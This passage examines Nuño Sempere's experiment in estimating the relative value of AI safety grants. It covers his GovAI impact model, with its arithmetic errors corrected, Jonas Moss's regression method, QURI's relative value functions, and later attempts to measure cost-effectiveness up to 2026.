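Sempere thought quick relative estimates might be good enough for a first evaluation where none exists, for finding out where people disagree, and for fairly low-level decisions. For "weighty decisions" he recommended slower methods, such as an explicit model of how a grant has its effect. In such a model, the evaluator splits the path from money to result into steps and estimates each one.

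Sempere had assumed that estimating the final outcome directly, for instance in basis points of existential risk (hundredths of a percentage point), would take too much effort. By September 2022 he had become more convinced that people can do it meaningfully, "although at some expense". He could also imagine senior and junior grantmakers using ratios to align their intuitions, but he didn't expect this to happen, perhaps because the people able to do such work would have more valuable projects.

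### The cost of valuing every grant

Sempere estimated that the whole experiment took 20 to 40 hours, including his own time on preparation, reminders and the write-up. That is 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, which he thought practice might reduce to one. He guessed that funders in effective altruism make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so the equivalent of half to two full-time people could evaluate them all, fewer than he had expected. At the middle of his ranges, about 550 grants at 3.6 hours each, the work would take roughly 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. He warned that in practice the work would be spread over many people, who would lose time switching tasks and coordinating.

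The sum assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of grants, but sorting takes more comparisons per grant as the number of grants rises. Merge sort needs at most 2.3 comparisons per grant for nine grants, but up to about nine per grant for a thousand. Sempere's solution was to divide the grants into buckets, compare them within each bucket, and then compare the best grant from each. This limits the number of comparisons but brings back the weakness of the hierarchical tree, in which one bad comparison can distort a whole group of grants.

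Lifland was more excited about evaluating whole organisations and research agendas in depth than about extending shallow estimates to every grant. The experiment partly supports his view, because participants had 13 to 20 minutes per grant, including discussion, and often contradicted themselves. The same 2,000 hours would be enough to spend 50 hours on each of 40 organisations.

### An explicit model of GovAI

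Sempere sketched a model of GovAI, the group that received the Oxford grant, to show what the slower method might look like. GovAI had published an account of how its work was meant to reduce risk, and he turned one path from it into four steps. The model's outcome is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks people can do, goes well for humanity. He gave each step a single number, then a range.

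| Step | Single number | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| It happens in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Product | 16.2 basis points | | 5.2 basis points |

The last row is a recalculation, and neither of its figures matches Sempere's. For the single numbers, he reported 8.1 basis points, half the recalculated 16.2. He wrote that GovAI moved the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Also multiplying by the initial 50% gives 8.1, but that step is a mistake because the five-point rise is already the whole effect.

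Sempere reported 52 basis points for the ranges, ten times the recalculated mean, so he may have misplaced a decimal point. When he later converted the result into money, he used a third figure, 72 basis points.

Sempere told readers that moving from single numbers to ranges had raised the estimate about sixfold. With the arithmetic corrected, the estimate instead fell by about two thirds. It fell because Sempere had also changed his inputs, and he noted in the code that he had become less optimistic about the last step. When the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so ranges with the same means as the single numbers would have given the same expected value. The ranges do show the uncertainty, with a 90% interval for the product of roughly 0.06 to 20 basis points.

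Sempere considered the explicit model "much more legible" than the relative estimates, because readers can see its parts and challenge them. The model's errors partly support his view, since anyone with a calculator can find them in the post itself, whereas discovering that the extractor had reversed a participant's view of Ought and MIRI required the raw data and the code. But someone still has to check the model, which produced three published answers from four inputs, the largest nine times the smallest.

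His conclusion about GovAI still holds after the correction. He used Linch Zhang's estimate that removing one basis point of existential risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion. Even 5.2 basis points would then be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, far more than GovAI's budget. But that range covers all of GovAI's work, and the experiment had asked about one grant of $429,770. To value the grant, an evaluator would also have to estimate how much of GovAI's effect depended on it, the same counterfactual question the participants had found hard.

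Lifland thought the model too optimistic and trusted it even less than most rough calculations, because it left out field-building (bringing people into AI governance and training them). He expected most of GovAI's impact to come from field-building, and believed GovAI did too. Sempere replied that he disagreed with Lifland most on this point. He had based his key number, the five-point improvement, mainly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, becoming head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He took this as a promising sign that GovAI was getting people into places where they could act on safety. He conceded that the estimate was very crude and that a better one might be anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5, but he still found it meaningful.

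Lifland objected to the model's structure, so better inputs would not resolve his objection. Omitting a path makes an estimate too low and exaggerating one makes it too high, and nobody can tell which error is larger until someone models the missing path. Sempere accepted that clearly explaining how a project works may take too long for a small grant, but he hoped evaluators could reuse templates.

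### Moss's regression

The statistician Jonas Moss took up the other half of the problem in October 2022 and looked for a better way to turn inconsistent ratios into a scale. Moss starts from the assumption that each item has a true value in the estimator's mind and that each answer is the true ratio multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

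This is an ordinary linear regression. The method fixes one item's value at 1 and finds the values for the others that minimize the squared errors. It works for any set of questions that links all the items, so the software no longer has to prevent circular comparisons or trace thousands of paths.

The regression also weights the answers more sensibly. In Sempere's example with three paths from item B to item A, the extractor weighted the paths equally and got 31. The regression weighted each path by one divided by its number of answers and got about 28, which is closer to the direct comparison of 25.

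The typical size of the leftover errors measures a person's inconsistency. For five of the six researchers in the March trial, Moss found values between 0.86 and 1.04 in natural logarithms, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 from that person's own fitted scale. Gavin Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about nine, although Sempere had judged him generally consistent. Moss traced this to a few extreme answers, and removing four of them lowered Leech's score to 0.87, in line with the others. Moss recommends robust regression for future work because it limits the influence of such outliers.

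Moss also measured how well the six agreed, using a coefficient that equals 1 when everyone gives identical values. The result was 0.70, which impressed Moss, though Sempere had stressed a "wide gap" between the researchers in the same answers. Both descriptions are accurate because the coefficient compares disagreement between people with differences between items, and the items varied widely, from a wiki stub to the founding paper of information theory.

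If the logarithms of the items' true values have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and each judge errs independently with a standard deviation of one, the coefficient will be about 0.9. Yet the gap between two judges on the same item will have a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 26. If the items' values vary by only half an order of magnitude, the coefficient for the same judges will be 0.2. A funder therefore can't infer much from high agreement on a very mixed list about how well the judges would agree on a shortlist of similar grants.

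Moss advises participants not to strive for consistency. If they work out each answer from earlier ones, their ratings depend on the order of the questions, whereas the regression works best when every answer is a fresh judgment. This advice conflicts with Sempere's earlier plan to have participants adjust their numbers until they were consistent. Moss's argument is stronger, at least for the first round, because people who make their answers consistent also hide how uncertain they are.

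The method can also handle ranges, using the middle of each range on the logarithmic scale and giving wide ranges less weight. Moss doubted that ranges are worth the effort, because the scatter in the comparisons involving an item already shows how unsure the person is about it. But scatter only reflects uncertainty that makes answers vary, so it misses a mistaken belief that the person applies the same way every time. The regression also can't handle grants that did harm, because a negative ratio has no logarithm.

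In a later post, *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*, Moss traced ratio questions back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and proposed trying them on academic research. Moss had also suggested mostly asking the easier question of which of two items is better, and adding only enough ratio questions to set the scale.

### Ratios as a way to store estimates

Sempere had noted that ratios might be a good format for recording estimates even if they failed as a quick way to get them from people. QURI developed that idea in May 2023 as "relative value functions". An estimator writes a short program that takes the names of any two items and returns a distribution for the ratio of their values. The program works out each ratio from a few underlying estimates, so nobody has to compare every pair.

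The advantage comes from uncertainty that two items share. QURI's example starts from a guess that giving an average person $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, which makes $5 worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. A reader who has only those two ranges and treats them as independent will conclude that $5 is worth between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as much as $1, with more than a one in three chance that $1 is worth more. The true ratio is about 5, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how money converts into health, and that conversion rate is the same for both amounts, so it cancels when one is divided by the other.

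The program draws thousands of possible values for the conversion rate and uses the same draws for both items, so the uncertainty in the rate cancels when the items are compared. Two grants for similar research could also share an uncertain quantity, such as the chance that anyone will use that kind of research.

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that a consistent table of ratios contains no more information than one of its rows. A row gives every item's value relative to one reference item, and dividing any two of those values gives the ratio between them. Gooen replied that this works only if the row also records how the uncertainties are correlated, and that in practice lists of values in a single unit almost never do. The commenter accepted the point.

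The objection is still mathematically correct, because a list in one unit that stored all the shared draws would hold the same information. Relative values are just more convenient, since estimators can compare similar things first and choose a unit later. QURI also acknowledged that a single ratio works poorly for values that may be zero or negative, and suggested returning a linked pair of distributions instead, though neither format makes the underlying estimates more accurate.

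In 2023, Sempere tried the format on animal welfare charities in *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities*. He rated the quality of his own estimates at one star out of five "at most" and mentioned that he had since taken a leave of absence from QURI.

### From 2023 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on AI safety grants, or the independent second set of estimates that Sempere had proposed. On the funding site Manifund, Mikolaj Kniejski, who was planning a review of AI safety organisations, searched for cost-effectiveness estimates and found only four, including Sempere's own earlier work on longtermist organisations and one from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), whose models were meant to support decisions rather than determine them,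 valued a prize competition, a workshop and a social event in "quality-adjusted research years", an invented unit much like the one Sempere had given up in 2021.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, published by the blogger Scott Alexander in August 2024, was the closest thing to a successor. He asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, and most of those he excluded came from people who had failed a comprehension question. One of the goods was $1 million in the hands of a capable grantmaker with good values. The median answer implied that a researcher was worth $125,000, though individual answers varied widely. Results differed little between respondents with policy experience and those with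 technical experience.

Commenters used the medians to calculate other relative values. A typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 technical researchers, and an academic was worth about five. Improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about $8.1 million, or 13 academics. One reader thought this was far too low, given that the US government has a $6 trillion budget and can bind all the leading AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy such an improvement.

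Part of the dispute was about what the five points meant. Alexander's survey defined them as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile of outcomes, with each respondent judging which outcomes were good. As in the March trial, people had to define for themselves the quantity they were estimating.

Alexander's method was easier than Sempere's but less able to reveal mistakes. Every respondent valued everything against the same unit, so no two answers could contradict each other, and nobody learned whether a different unit would have given different ratios. The survey also asked about types of goods, such as "a journalist", rather than real grants whose results someone could look up. Alexander recommended the numbers only as a very rough starting point.

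Demand for such estimates continued. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities, as GiveWell does for global health charities. Respondents mostly said no. Manifund had analysed YouTube channels about AI safety but, according to one reply, was not preparing any other analyses of this kind. Longview Philanthropy said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

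In the same discussion, Claire Zabel, a longtime grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that estimates in this field go out of date quickly, a problem Sempere's experiment had not addressed. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. By comparison, a single study that GiveWell relies on took eight years. This is a strong argument against spending heavily on estimates of future grants. It applies much less to grants made years ago, like the nine from 2018, though judging those helps a funder only if the lessons still hold.

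Language models have since made explicit models much faster to write. At the start of 2025 QURI released Squiggle AI, which writes an estimate in Squiggle from a plain request, in three minutes or less and for 10 to 35 cents. Gooen reported that building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. But the program's estimates were often overconfident, and different runs on the same question could give very different results, so QURI recommended generating several and adjusting them by hand. QURI had no numerical measure of the estimates' quality, partly because nobody knows the right answers. Squiggle AI ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model much weaker than those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a test of newer language models on the nine grants.

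Open Philanthropy does not seem to have responded publicly to the experiment. Its published criteria for AI governance grants include cost-effectiveness, track record and strategic judgment, which it weighs "holistically". In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, published the rejection letter. In it, Open Philanthropy judged that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar", but gave no scores and did not say where the bar was. The group's head wanted funders to adopt written rubrics that award points for each criterion. A rubric would make decisions easier to explain, but its writers would still have to decide how many points each kind of success is worth.

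Another approach uses later funding to measure success. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) examines Timaeus, an AI safety group that raised $599,700 in 2023 and merged in June 2026 into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Crediting Timaeus with 20% of that money, or $32 million, gives its early donors a 53-fold return. Crediting it with half, roughly its share of the founding team, would give a 133-fold return. The calculation needs no panel or ratios, but it measures how much a large funder came to value the group, so it can't show whether that funder was right.
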